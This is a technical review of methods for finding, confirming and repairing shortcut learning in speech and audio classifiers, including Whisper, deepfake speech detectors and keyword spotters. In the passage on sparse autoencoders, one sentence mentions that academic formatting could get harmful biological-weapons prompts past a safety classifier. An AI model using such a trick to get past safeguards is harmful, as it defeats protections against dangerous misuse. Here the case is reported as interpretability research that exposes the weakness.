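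The evidence is much weaker in *Houston we have a Divergence* (Koudounas and Giobergia, 2024), which applied the same search to recordings from NASA's Apollo missions. The labels included the speaker, the noise level and the speaking rate, so a subgroup could be short, noisy recordings of Neil Armstrong. One version of the speech recogniser Whisper had a word error rate of 80.0% overall and 83.0% on its worst subgroup, with a $t$ of 2.41. That difference would fail the Bonferroni correction even if the search had covered only four subgroups. The recordings in this subgroup also had little noise, so their higher error rate is hard to explain except by fast speech or chance. The 80.0% overall error rate is a more basic problem than the three-point gap.

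Another remedy is to find the subgroups in one set of clips and measure them again in another. About one of the 25 false alarms would pass a second test at the 5% level. *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Speech Models* (Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) searches for subgroups in the validation data, which are clips held back during training, and measures them again on test clips from other speakers. It also removes near-duplicate subgroups. If accuracy is 39 points below average for young women and 41 points below for young women in clips longer than ten seconds, it keeps only the first subgroup, because clip length adds just two points to the gap.

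Someone still has to listen to the errors in a subgroup that passes. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on transcribing Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, sorts errors into four types: misrecognized sounds, different spellings, words split or joined in the wrong place, and reference texts that don't match the recording. More training can help with misrecognized sounds but not with a wrong reference.

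### Grouping clips without labels

Subgroup search can only find problems that the labels describe. Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Leveraging confidence models for identifying challenging data subgroups in speech models* that privacy concerns can make it impractical to collect age, gender or origin once a product is in use. Clustering methods group clips by the numbers that a network or an explanation method produces, so the clips don't need labels.

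In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) use spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to cluster explanations. They make an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, and link each one to those most similar to it. From this network they compute a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between neighbouring values indicates how many well-separated groups there are. A person then looks at each group.

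For the horse pictures with the copyright tag, SpRAy found four groups, one for each way the classifier recognised a horse: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by a tag in an upright picture, or by a tag in a wide picture. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The aeroplane result is more impressive because the researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the problem. A second network needed square inputs, so a program added borders to pictures that weren't square. The borders around aeroplanes were usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use them to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the program filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

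An engineer could apply SpRAy to spectrograms, but a shortcut has to look similar from one heatmap to the next. SpRAy would probably group clips that share a steady hum, since the hum stays at the same frequencies. A cough at a random moment would appear in a different column each time, so those clips might end up in different clusters. Brain scans are easier because the anatomy is in roughly the same place in each one. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) used SpRAy on such scans.

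The user also has to decide how many groups to look for, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls a critical decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used SpRAy to label images by whether they contained a shortcut. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. Those few images are often the ones a model gets wrong, so SpRAy may work poorly on the errors an engineer most needs to explain.

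SpRAy groups clips by how the model appears to have classified them, whether or not it was right. To check whether groups also differ in their errors, an engineer can use a measure from *SURE-Tagger* (2026), which clusters recordings and then compares their transcription errors. If $e_i$ is the error on clip $i$, $\mu$ the overall average and $\mu_g$ the average in group $g$, the share of the variation in errors that lies between groups is

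$$\eta^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_g \sum_{i \in g} (e_i - \mu_g)^2}{\sum_i (e_i - \mu)^2}$$

For the invented test with 80 noisy clips, where each error counts as 1 and each correct output as 0, $\eta^2$ is only 0.035. The classifier gets noisy clips wrong six times as often as quiet ones, but knowing whether a clip is noisy helps little in predicting whether the classifier will get it right.

DOMINO looks for groups of errors directly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, first use a network such as CLIP, which represents images and their captions as lists of numbers in the same space, so that a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog". They then assume that every example belongs to one of several hidden groups $S_j$ and fit the groups to make this quantity as large as possible over all the examples:

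$$\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z \mid S_j)\,P(y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers for an example, $y$ its label and $\hat y$ the model's output. A larger $\gamma$ favours groups with the same kind of mistake over groups with similar content. To describe a group, the program averages $z$ over its members, subtracts the average for the group's most common class and picks the phrase closest to the result. If the members were pictures of dogs in snow, subtracting the average for dogs should leave something near "snow".

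Eyuboglu and colleagues tested DOMINO on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, in 1,235 cases where they knew which group the model handled badly. The cause was a rare type of example, a misleading correlation or a high rate of wrong labels. DOMINO found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the first phrase it suggested correctly named 35 to 41% of the groups, depending on the cause.

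For photographs with a misleading correlation, grouping the examples by label and output, as a confusion matrix does, worked better than using the fitted groups. An engineer looking for a shortcut the model has learned should therefore start by listening to all the clips in one cell, such as those of "three" that the model called "tree". Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that tools that search for groups can create a false sense of security, since a model may fail on groups they never find.

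The DOMINO paper does not test the method on sound. CLAP could replace CLIP, but it would probably be better at separating clips by the sounds in them, such as dogs or traffic, than by the microphone used to record them.

### From explanations to the names of sounds

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) tests a program that describes in words what a sound classifier relies on. The researchers built their test from a part of AudioSet in which annotators had marked when each sound starts and stops. They chose five classes and paired each with a context sound that often occurs alongside it, such as laughter with applause.

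The researchers made two datasets for each pair. Every clip of the target class contained the context sound in one dataset, and none did in the other. The clips for the other four classes were the same in both and never contained the context sound. Each class had 500 clips, 50 of them for testing. For each of the ten datasets, they trained a small network on top of a fixed, pretrained audio encoder.

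The score is the average of the recall for the target class and the recall for all other clips, so a model that never outputs the target class gets 0.5. Each cell with two scores gives the result on test clips with the context sound first, then without it:

| Target and context | Trained with context | Trained without context | Concepts reported for the model trained with context |
|---|---|---|---|
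| Applause, laughter | 0.94, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.90 | Laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | 0.79, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.86 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 0.89, 0.71 | 0.85, 0.76 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.90, 0.77 | 0.81, 0.81 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85, 0.58 | 0.83, 0.83 | Speaking, water splashing |

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes counted a shortcut as learned if the model trained with the context did significantly worse without it. This happened for laughter, wind, male speech and female speech, but not for the clock. Without a woman's voice, the "liquid" model did only slightly better than a model that never outputs "liquid".

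However, the two sets of target clips are different recordings, so one set may be easier. The models trained without the context sound can be used to check this. For birds, such a model also did 0.08 worse on the clips without wind, nearly half of the 0.18 drop in the model trained with wind. The wind shortcut may therefore be weaker than it looks. The applause shortcut is probably stronger than it looks, because the clips with laughter were harder for a model that had not learned to use the laughter.

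The program then tries to name each shortcut without being told what it is. For 30 clips per class, it silences all but the 10% of the sound ranked highest by the random-forest explainer from the planted-cough experiment. Six audio-language models describe what remains. Five concepts are drawn from each model's descriptions, and these must recur in several clips and distinguish the class from the others. The program keeps a concept if it came from at least three of the six models.

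The program named three of the four shortcuts. Five models agreed on laughter, five on male speech and four on speaking. For birds, it reported only "continuous sound", which three models agreed on. An engineer would have to listen to the clips to discover that this was wind. The program never reported the clock, and it reported none of the context sounds for the models trained without them.

The descriptions also contained mistakes. The audio-language models described dense applause as an explosion and a small dog's high-pitched bark as sneezing. For the applause model trained without laughter, four of the six audio-language models reported a beep. Half of the 30 clips contained music, and a short piece of music between two silences can sound like a beep. Agreement between models therefore doesn't prove that the sound is real, since the same editing can mislead several of them. Voting can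 also discard a correct answer, as when only one of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, named the wind.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes see the unexpected concepts as a strength because they can point to shortcuts nobody planned. For example, 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels, and the program reported "crowd noise". But the researchers did not remove the crowd noise to see whether the model depended on it, and applause usually comes with a crowd.

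The program succeeded in three of only four tests, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The test conditions were also favourable. Every target clip contained the context sound, while a real shortcut may be present in only some of them. Laughter and speech are easy to recognise, unlike the hiss of a particular microphone. The researchers tried six thresholds and two ways of masking before reporting results for one combination, which would make the method look better than it is if they chose that combination for its results.

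None of the five target classes was a type of speech. The top 10% of a ten-second AudioSet clip is a full second of sound, but in a one-second clip of "three" it is a tenth of a second, which would be hard for an audio-language model to describe usefully. The program also summarises what a model uses for a whole class, so to study errors, an engineer would need to run it only on misclassified clips, such as 30 clips of "three" that the model classified as "tree".

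The workload may be another obstacle. If the explainer needs 3,000 altered versions of each clip, as in the earlier benchmark, 30 clips require 90,000 runs of the classifier and 180 descriptions. At 30 clips per word, all 35 words in Speech Commands require about 3.2 million runs and 6,300 descriptions. The runs are quick with a small keyword spotter but not with a large encoder.

### Descriptions from inside the network

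The program above treats the classifier as a closed box. Other methods look for concepts in its internal values. TCAV, which Adebayo and colleagues included in their user study, begins with a concept that the engineer suspects, such as a hum. The engineer runs clips with and without a hum through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart from the values in one hidden layer. This gives a direction $v$, along which the values become more hum-like. If $a$ stands for the values that a clip produces in that layer, then

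$$\nabla_a z_c \cdot v$$

measures how the logit of class $c$ would change if the clip moved a little in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of a class's clips for which this is positive. If it is 90% for "angry" and random directions give about 50%, the hum probably pushes the output towards "angry".

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes note that a few researchers have adapted concept methods to music and vocal health assessment. Like subgroup search, TCAV is weak at finding unknown shortcuts, because someone has to think of a shortcut, such as the hum, before testing for it.

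Another approach is to describe in words what individual neurons respond to. In *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (October 2026), Das and Hitzler trained two small networks to classify music genres and instruments, and examined the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer of each. They tagged clips by comparing their acoustic measurements with the training data, labelling the quarter with the most high-frequency energy "bright" and the quarter with the least "dark". For each neuron, a program searched for a combination of tags, such as "soft and melodic", that matched clips that activated the neuron strongly but not clips that activated it weakly. Das and Hitzler accepted a description if at least half of the new clips that fitted it activated the neuron strongly.

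Several neurons passed, but the test was easier than it would be for most speech classifiers, because the tags came from the same 57 acoustic measurements that the networks received as input. A network that works from spectrograms can learn patterns that no tag describes. Das and Hitzler also did not use the descriptions to explain any of the networks' errors.

In larger networks, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so no single name fits. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that turns the values $x$ of one layer into a much longer list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

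$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps only the largest values, so only a few features can be active at once. As a result, each feature tends to represent one recognisable thing, such as laughter or a rising pitch.

In *AR&D*, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio. For each feature, they scored clips by multiplying the feature's average activation by the share of the clip in which it was active, and kept the four highest-scoring clips. One model described those clips, and another summarised what the descriptions had in common.

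Experts listened to the clips for 50 of the named features and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names given to the network's ordinary neurons. The 4.29 rating is higher than one would expect from *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which had judged that audio models could not yet describe such features reliably. However, Faisal and colleagues had first filtered the features for consistency, so the rating does not apply to all of them.

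Faisal and colleagues also changed features to see whether the output would change. Raising a feature linked to happiness changed the answer to "happy" for 75% of neutral clips and 68% of sad ones, while changing ordinary neurons did so for 13% and 8%, respectively. Raising the features can therefore influence the output, but they did not test whether these features cause the model's usual mistakes.

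*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to diagnosing real misclassifications. It studies a known fault in Whisper, which sometimes outputs words for recordings that contain no speech. For recordings without speech, the paper counts an error whenever Whisper's calculated probability of no speech is too low.

One study examined false detections by Whisper, a fault that nobody had planted. It trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper's encoder and fitted a simple classifier to predict from the features which recordings would cause an error. It then took the features with the largest weights and shifted them in the opposite direction while Whisper ran. False detections fell by 70%, and transcriptions of real speech were hardly worse. Since shifting the features removed most of the errors, the features were connected with the cause or with something close to it.

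Even so, the procedure can reduce the errors without anyone knowing what the features represent, so it may not reveal whether music, wind or a distant television causes the errors. Finding that out may require looking at many features at once. When Aparin and colleagues tried to erase a concept such as an accent or an emotion from the encoders' values, they had to remove 19% to 27% of the features. The features also depend partly on chance, since a little over half of them reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed.

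A sparse autoencoder may not be necessary for this kind of work. Aparin and colleagues cite research on text in which a simple linear classifier, trained directly on a network's internal values, did just as well on several tasks. But they also describe a case where a sparse autoencoder's features exposed a shortcut in a text classifier for prompts about biological weapons. The classifier treated academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless, so people could use that formatting to get harmful prompts past it. For Whisper, an engineer could take the features with the largest weights, play the recordings that activate each one most strongly, and listen for what they share.

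## How is a suspected cause confirmed and repaired?

Suppose an engineer listens to the recordings that triggered Whisper's false detections and hears wind in most of them. Wind may be the cause, but the recordings may also have something else in common. To test this, the engineer adds wind to recordings that Whisper handles correctly and removes it from recordings that cause errors, keeping everything else the same. If wind is the cause, adding it should create errors and removing it should correct them. A cause suggested by a heatmap or a cluster of errors needs the same kind of test. For example, Becker and colleagues tested one by changing the pitch of the AudioMNIST recordings.

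### Was it the cue or the damage?

As with trimmed silence, an edit may lower performance only because it damages evidence the model was right to use. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) look for edits that avoid this ambiguity. They tested detectors of synthetic speech on ASVspoof 2019, where genuine recordings tend to have longer silences. Adding four seconds of silence before the speech changes the suspected cue but leaves the voice unchanged. Removing all frequencies below 2,000 Hz made every detector much worse, but this is poor evidence of a shortcut because the edit removes much of the voice.

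Rubio and colleagues measured a detection cost, a weighted sum of missed fakes and false alarms, at a fixed decision threshold. Adding silence to the start of every recording, genuine or synthetic, raised the cost from 0.004 to about 0.26 for a detector trained without trimming. For a detector whose training included random trimming of non-speech parts, the cost fell from 0.203 to about 0.18. A telephone codec, which distorts both genuine and synthetic speech, raised the two detectors' costs by more similar proportions, 81% and 68%. The contrast suggests that the first detector relied on silence.

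The test may have been harsher than intended. The detectors accept only about four seconds of audio, so if the researchers added the silence before cutting recordings to that length, almost no speech remained. However, silence added at the end should not push speech past the cutoff, and it still raised the cost from 0.004 to about 0.18.

Changing the suspected cause by increasing amounts gives better evidence than changing it once. Abu Ayoub and colleagues made the background changes in SpurAudio progressively harder and found that the loss of accuracy grew consistently, as expected if the background is the cause.

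### Three detectors with different cues

Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, started from attributions and then tested them with edits. They trained three detectors on ASVspoof 5, a newer collection of genuine and synthetic speech. Each detector combined WavLM with a different classifier, and the equal error rates were 4.06% with AASIST, 5.26% with CA-MHFA and 3.98% with SLS.

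The researchers applied integrated gradients to WavLM's output, which has one frame for every 20 milliseconds of sound. As a baseline they used the average frame from genuine training recordings, because a list of zeros would be unlike anything the classifiers had received. They then added up the scores over all layers $l$ and all numbers $d$ in each frame $t$:

$$A_t = \sum_l \sum_d \text{IG}_{l,t,d}$$

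A positive $A_t$ means the frame raised the "synthetic" score compared with the baseline, and a negative value means the frame lowered it. The researchers averaged these values over six frames, about 120 milliseconds, to reduce noise.

Three researchers reviewed 100 selected recordings. All three detectors had confidently classified 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and the other 20 were close to the thresholds. The researchers listened on headphones while looking at the spectrogram and the attributions. For each detector, they marked the region with the highest scores, chose a type of cue from a list (silence, breath, codec noise and so on) and rated how concentrated the scores were. This took about 40 person-hours.

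For AASIST, the high scores were mostly in quiet parts and background sound, especially unusually clean silence and abrupt changes in noise. For CA-MHFA, they were in short stretches of speech, such as "s" sounds and robotic-sounding vowels or consonants. For SLS, they were spread out, with peaks at word boundaries and where the spectrum had gaps or unnatural high frequencies. The detectors shared few cues, but natural breathing counted towards "genuine" in all three.

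These descriptions summarise human judgements, and the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed. They also don't fit every recording. In the paper's main example, AASIST's top region was an "s", although it usually focused on the parts without speech.

The detectors failed in similar ways on heavily compressed audio. Most of their confident errors involved strong compression, and they often labelled compressed genuine speech as synthetic. These shared failures may be why combining the three scores reduced the EER only to 3.77%, barely better than SLS alone.

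### The masking results

To test the descriptions, Staněk and colleagues made four changes across the whole evaluation set:

- **Silence:** they replaced 90% of each non-speech frame in WavLM's output with the average silence from genuine recordings.
- **Loud speech sounds:** they replaced the loudest speech frames in WavLM's output with the average of the nearest unmasked frames.
- **Frequency band:** they reduced the energy between 1,000 and 1,600 Hz in the sound to a tenth.
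- **Loudness range:** they made loud parts of the sound quieter and then amplified the whole recording, which also raised the background noise.

Each cell gives the figures for AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS, in that order. The last two columns use the original threshold:

| Change | EER | Synthetic speech accepted as genuine | Genuine speech labelled synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06%, 5.26%, 3.98% | 4.06%, 5.26%, 3.98% | 4.06%, 5.26%, 3.98% |
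| Silence | 5.08%, 5.32%, 4.54% | 99.99%, 5.50%, 47.01% | 0.01%, 5.19%, 0.90% |
| Loud speech sounds | 17.81%, 5.17%, 4.03% | 22.41%, 5.12%, 5.64% | 8.73%, 5.20%, 3.20% |
| Frequency band | 4.53%, 5.55%, 4.53% | 3.97%, 4.83%, 4.30% | 4.48%, 6.05%, 4.52% |
| Loudness range | 6.78%, 7.67%, 7.32% | 4.61%, 3.86%, 4.18% | 8.38%, 11.93%, 9.82% |

Masking silence raised AASIST's EER by only one percentage point, yet at the original threshold AASIST accepted nearly every synthetic recording. Both figures are correct. Suppose a detector gives synthetic recordings scores around 3 and genuine ones scores around −3, and labels anything above 0 synthetic. If an edit lowers every score by 10, all the synthetic recordings fall below 0 and pass as genuine. But they still score about 6 points higher than the genuine recordings, so a threshold of −10 would separate the two groups as well as before. Calculating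 the EER involves finding that new threshold. In general, if an edit lowers every score $s$ by $b$, the share of synthetic recordings that pass at a fixed threshold $\tau$ becomes

$$P(s - b \le \tau) = P(s \le \tau + b)$$

which can approach 100% while the EER stays the same. AUC would miss the shift too, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A deployed detector keeps its threshold, so anyone testing an edit should report the errors at that threshold as well as the EER.

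### Did the mask itself cause the change?

The silence result shows that AASIST's scores depend strongly on the frames without speech, and Staněk and colleagues take this as confirmation that AASIST relies on them. However, the mask inserted average *genuine* silence, which may itself have pushed the scores towards "genuine". Scores for real recordings moved that way too, and the share of them that AASIST labelled synthetic fell from 4.06% to 0.01%. The EER hardly rose, so AASIST could still separate the classes without most of the detail in the silent frames. Inserting average silence from synthetic recordings would be a useful control. If the scores then moved towards "synthetic", the type of silence would matter, and not just the editing.

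Masking silence barely affected CA-MHFA, which fits well with the description of it as relying on flaws in speech sounds. But if that description is right, masking loud speech sounds should have hurt CA-MHFA most. Instead, its EER fell slightly, while AASIST's rose to 17.81%.

The researchers suggest that the averaging left an unnatural trace, which pushed AASIST towards classifying recordings as synthetic. That would explain why AASIST labelled more genuine recordings synthetic, 8.73% instead of 4.06%. It doesn't explain the larger rise, from 4.06% to 22.41%, in synthetic recordings accepted as genuine, because an extra sign of synthesis should have made those easier to catch. AASIST may use loud speech more than its attributions suggest. For CA-MHFA, the mask may have missed the relevant sounds, since the loudest frames are mostly vowels and many of the regions highlighted for CA-MHFA were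 consonants. Averaging the same number of randomly chosen frames would show how much harm the edit does by itself, and masking only the "s" sounds would be a fairer test of CA-MHFA.

Both masks have a further problem because WavLM uses the rest of the recording to calculate each output frame. A frame from a pause can therefore contain information about nearby speech, and masking a vowel's frames may leave traces of the vowel in other frames. Editing the sound before it enters WavLM avoids this.

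Editing the sound can also have side effects. Elabid and Arar padded recordings with zeros to a length of four seconds and measured how much WavLM's values for the original part changed. In 500 random training recordings, the values at layer 4 changed by an average of 31% of their usual size, or 44% when silence was trimmed first. WavLM Base's first layer rescales its values by their mean and spread over the whole recording, so the added zeros affect the values for the original part too. Masking the padding in the later layers reduced the changes to 15% and 34%. Silencing a word with zeros probably has a similar effect on the model's values for the words around it. The effect on decisions can still be small. In one comparison, the EER on ASVspoof 2019 was 1.48% without padding and 1.23% with it.

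Elabid and Arar also checked whether a side effect of trimming explained its benefit. Their classifiers used only the middle four seconds of a recording, so trimming a longer one mostly moved that window to different speech. They therefore analysed recordings of up to four seconds separately. For the three layers they checked, trimming the In-the-Wild test recordings helped mainly with these short ones, so the moving window could not explain the benefit.

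### Removing the shortcut from the training data

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, the most direct repair is to break its link with the label. Some speech generators add an inaudible watermark to everything they produce, so a detector can learn to look for the watermark if only the synthetic training recordings have one. To study this shortcut, Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, trained one AASIST detector on ASVspoof 2019 with watermarks on all the synthetic recordings and another on the same data without watermarks. They trimmed the silences so that the older silence shortcut would not interfere.

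They then made a repaired version. Its training data consisted of the original recordings plus a copy of every one, genuine or synthetic, with a watermark. Half of each class now had the watermark, so it no longer predicted the label. These are the EERs on two other collections, neither of which had watermarks:

| Training data | ASVspoof 2021 | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| No watermarks | 14.3% | 18.7% |
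| Watermarks on synthetic speech only | 23.0% | 27.4% |
| Copies of both classes with watermarks | 14.6% | 17.4% |

The comparison is strong evidence because the detectors differed only in their training data, and the repair brought the EERs back to about the level of the detector trained without the shortcut. But the case was easy, because the researchers knew exactly what the cue was and could add it to any recording, which is harder with the sound of a particular room.

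Removing a cue can fail if something else carries the same information. Noise reduction removed most of the advantage of silence in the Pitt corpus, but equalizing the loudness of the TORGO recordings left silence as predictive as before. Removal can also lower accuracy on the original test, where some loss is expected because the old score included the benefit of the shortcut. When Elabid and Arar trimmed both training and test recordings, the EER on ASVspoof 2019 rose by 3.7 to 7.2 points in their six main comparisons, while on In-the-Wild it fell by 2.0 to 4.4 points. Only three of the six falls were statistically clear after allowing for the small number of speakers.

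The repair in Rubio and colleagues' study reduced performance more. Training with random trimming made the detector almost insensitive to added silence, but its detection cost on unedited recordings was 0.203, compared with 0.004 after ordinary training. On ASVspoof 2021, where the silence shortcut is much weaker, the detection cost was 0.442, compared with 0.302 after ordinary training. The new training also added echo, background noise, codec effects and other changes, so trimming may not have caused the loss.

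Rubio and colleagues also tried adding the training data from ASVspoof 5, but this did not remove the shortcut, because that data has similar differences in silence. Adding silence to the start of the test recordings still raised the detection cost about sixteenfold, to about 0.10. That was lower than the 0.18 of the detector trained with trimming, so choosing a detector only by its sensitivity to silence would have meant choosing the worse one for this test.

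### Balancing groups of speakers

If a model does badly on a group that is rare in the training data, the obvious repair is to balance the data. Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What You Train Is What You Get* with detectors of synthetic speech, each trained on one of the 32 synthesis methods in ASVspoof 5. Detectors that used spectrograms and were trained only on data from women had an average gap of 0.64 percentage points between the equal error rates for men and women. Training on equal amounts of data from both sexes reduced the gap to 0.06 points. For detectors that used WavLM, it fell from 1.92 to 0.27 points.

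Balancing still reduced the gap on synthesis methods that a detector had not trained on, from 0.94 to 0.21 points for spectrograms but only from 1.59 to 1.49 for WavLM. The researchers think WavLM's pretraining built in information about gender that later training can't remove, but they did not test this by removing that information. Both kinds of detector also had EERs above 30% on the unfamiliar methods, which is a much larger problem than the gap.

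Fursule and colleagues then tried six ways of choosing the decision thresholds, most of them with separate thresholds for men and women. The average EER gap stayed at 1.317 points every time. It could not change, because each sex's EER is already measured at the threshold where that sex's two error rates are equal. Separate thresholds can change which sex gets more false alarms in a product, but they can't make the scores separate the classes better.

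In speech emotion recognition, Lin, Chou and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, compared several repairs. They selected training clips so that one sex had 20 times as many as the other for each emotion, and tested on the original, unaltered test set. Downsampling discards clips until the two sexes are equal, which here leaves only about 2 of every 21. Reweighting keeps them all but multiplies the loss for clips of emotion $c$ from group $g$ by

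$$\frac{n_c}{n_{c,g}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of clips with that emotion and $n_{c,g}$ the number from that group. A clip from the rarer sex gets a weight of 21 and one from the other sex 1.05. Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. PG-DRO is a version that uses estimated group labels.

| Method | F1 | Gap in recall between men and women |
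|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.651 | 0.278 |
| Reweighting | 0.646 | 0.171 |
| Downsampling | 0.598 | 0.094 |
| Group DRO | 0.627 | 0.199 |
| PG-DRO | 0.643 | 0.318 |
| Random answers | 0.360 | 0.060 |

PG-DRO widened the gap. Downsampling reduced it most but also lowered F1 most, while reweighting removed over a third of the gap with almost no loss in F1. Random answers had the smallest gap, so a repair that only equalises the groups may have done so by making the model worse for everyone. Reweighting still reduced the gap to 0.197 when it used speakers' sex as predicted by another model with 94.4% accuracy, which is useful if a company does not collect speakers' sex.

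### Retraining only the last layer

A repair that takes less compute replaces only the final layer, which turns the network's internal values into logits. The engineer sets aside some clips, groups them by label and shortcut, and takes the same number from each group. In the invented test with a background hum, the four groups were angry with hum (450 clips), angry without hum (50), calm without hum (450) and calm with hum (50), so a balanced set would contain 50 of each. The engineer then trains a new final layer on those 200 clips and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This can work if the network has learned about tone of voice but the final layer gives the hum too much weight. If the earlier layers never captured tone of voice, a new final layer can't recover it.

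In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why last-layer retraining sometimes helps even without balanced groups. On four image and text datasets, they found that the benefit came mainly from the retraining data being better balanced than the original training data. Retraining on data with the same imbalance brought no improvement. They did not test audio.

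Some versions do without group labels by giving more weight to examples that the original model got wrong. Automatic feature reweighting makes the weight of example $i$ proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ compensates for unequal class sizes and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with 0.9. In a speech collection, many of the examples with low probabilities could be mislabelled clips, so someone should check the labels first.

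Delzer and Bender compared repairs on images with little data and a very strong shortcut. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds training examples altered to break the shortcut, was the most consistent. Most other methods needed group labels, and there were too few examples without the shortcut to choose a method's settings reliably.

### New microphones and new places

An engineer who knows that the microphone affects a model's output can train the model to ignore differences between microphones. *Towards Microphone-Invariant Speech Representations for Transformer-Based Voice Disorder Detection* (2026) trains the model to produce similar internal values for speech whichever microphone picks it up. This improved average recall across all microphones for every encoder and every set of training devices. For microphones used in training, it reduced the gap in performance by up to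 76%. But when the training included one difficult phone, the Moto G9, the model seemed to do slightly worse on other devices.

A study of mosquito sounds shows how unpredictable such repairs can be. *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used about 271,000 recordings of nine species, 97.9% of them from a single recording condition. The published baseline for this collection had an average recall of 0.881 in familiar conditions and 0.175 in new ones, not far above the 0.111 expected from guessing. A small classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained encoder for animal sounds reached 0.305 in new conditions.

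Other changes lowered recall. Fine-tuning the encoder reduced it from 0.241 to 0.215 in a separate comparison. Drawing training clips more evenly from the five conditions lowered it by 0.071 with the strong animal-sound encoder, but raised it by 0.034 with the last layer of HuBERT, a speech encoder that did poorly on this task. The four smaller conditions have only 200 to 4,065 clips each, so sampling evenly repeats the same few recordings many times, and the model may memorise them. Gong and colleagues do not claim to know the reason, and their results come from one collection.

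### A worked diagnosis: "tree" heard as "three"

In a hypothetical test, a keyword spotter outputs "three" for 120 of 1,000 clips of "tree". An attribution of $z_{\text{three}} - z_{\text{tree}}$ highlights the start of the misclassified clips, many of which have a faint background hiss. Several causes could explain the errors. For some checks, the engineer also uses 500 quiet clips of "tree" that the model classifies correctly.

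| Possible cause | Check | Result that would rule it out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Five people type the word they hear, without seeing the label | Most type "tree" for nearly every clip | They do for 108 of the 120 |
| Speakers' voices | Convert the 108 clips to the voice of a speaker with few errors, and also rebuild them in their original voices | The new voice corrects no more clips than rebuilding does | 33 corrected by conversion, 31 by rebuilding |
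| Trimming cut off the "t" | Restore the start from the untrimmed recordings | The errors remain | 2 of 108 corrected |
| The microphone loses high frequencies | Apply the microphone's filter to the 500 correct clips | No more new errors than with a harmless filter | 6 new errors, compared with 5 |
| Hiss covers the "t" | Add hiss during the word only | No more new errors than with an equally loud rumble | 9 new errors, compared with 7 |
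| Hiss is a shortcut for "three" | Add hiss to the pause before the word only | No more new errors than with an equally loud rumble | 140 new errors, compared with 6 |

Wrong labels account for at most 12 of the errors, and there is little evidence for the next four causes. The rebuilt clips were an early clue, because the program may have removed some of the hiss. Hiss before the word leaves the "t" intact, so damage to the consonant can't have caused the 140 new errors. The rumble was as loud as the hiss, so a change in overall level is unlikely to have caused them either.

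The engineer also makes the opposite change, replacing the hissing pause in the 108 clips with a quiet one. This corrects 81 of them, while replacing it with a different hissing pause corrects 5. Hiss therefore explains most of the errors but not all. The model may have learned to associate hiss with "three" from the training data, where 30% of the "three" clips have hiss before the word, compared with 4% of the "tree" clips.

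To repair the model, the engineer copies the whole training set, adds hiss to every clip in the copy and retrains on both versions. As a control, the engineer trains another model for as long on two unaltered copies of the training set, using the same random seeds, because retraining alone would correct some of the errors. The engineer can't use the old test clips to judge whether the repair worked, because they were already used to choose both the hypothesis and the repair. The final test uses 1,000 new clips of each word, from new speakers in new rooms, and nobody changes the models after seeing the results.

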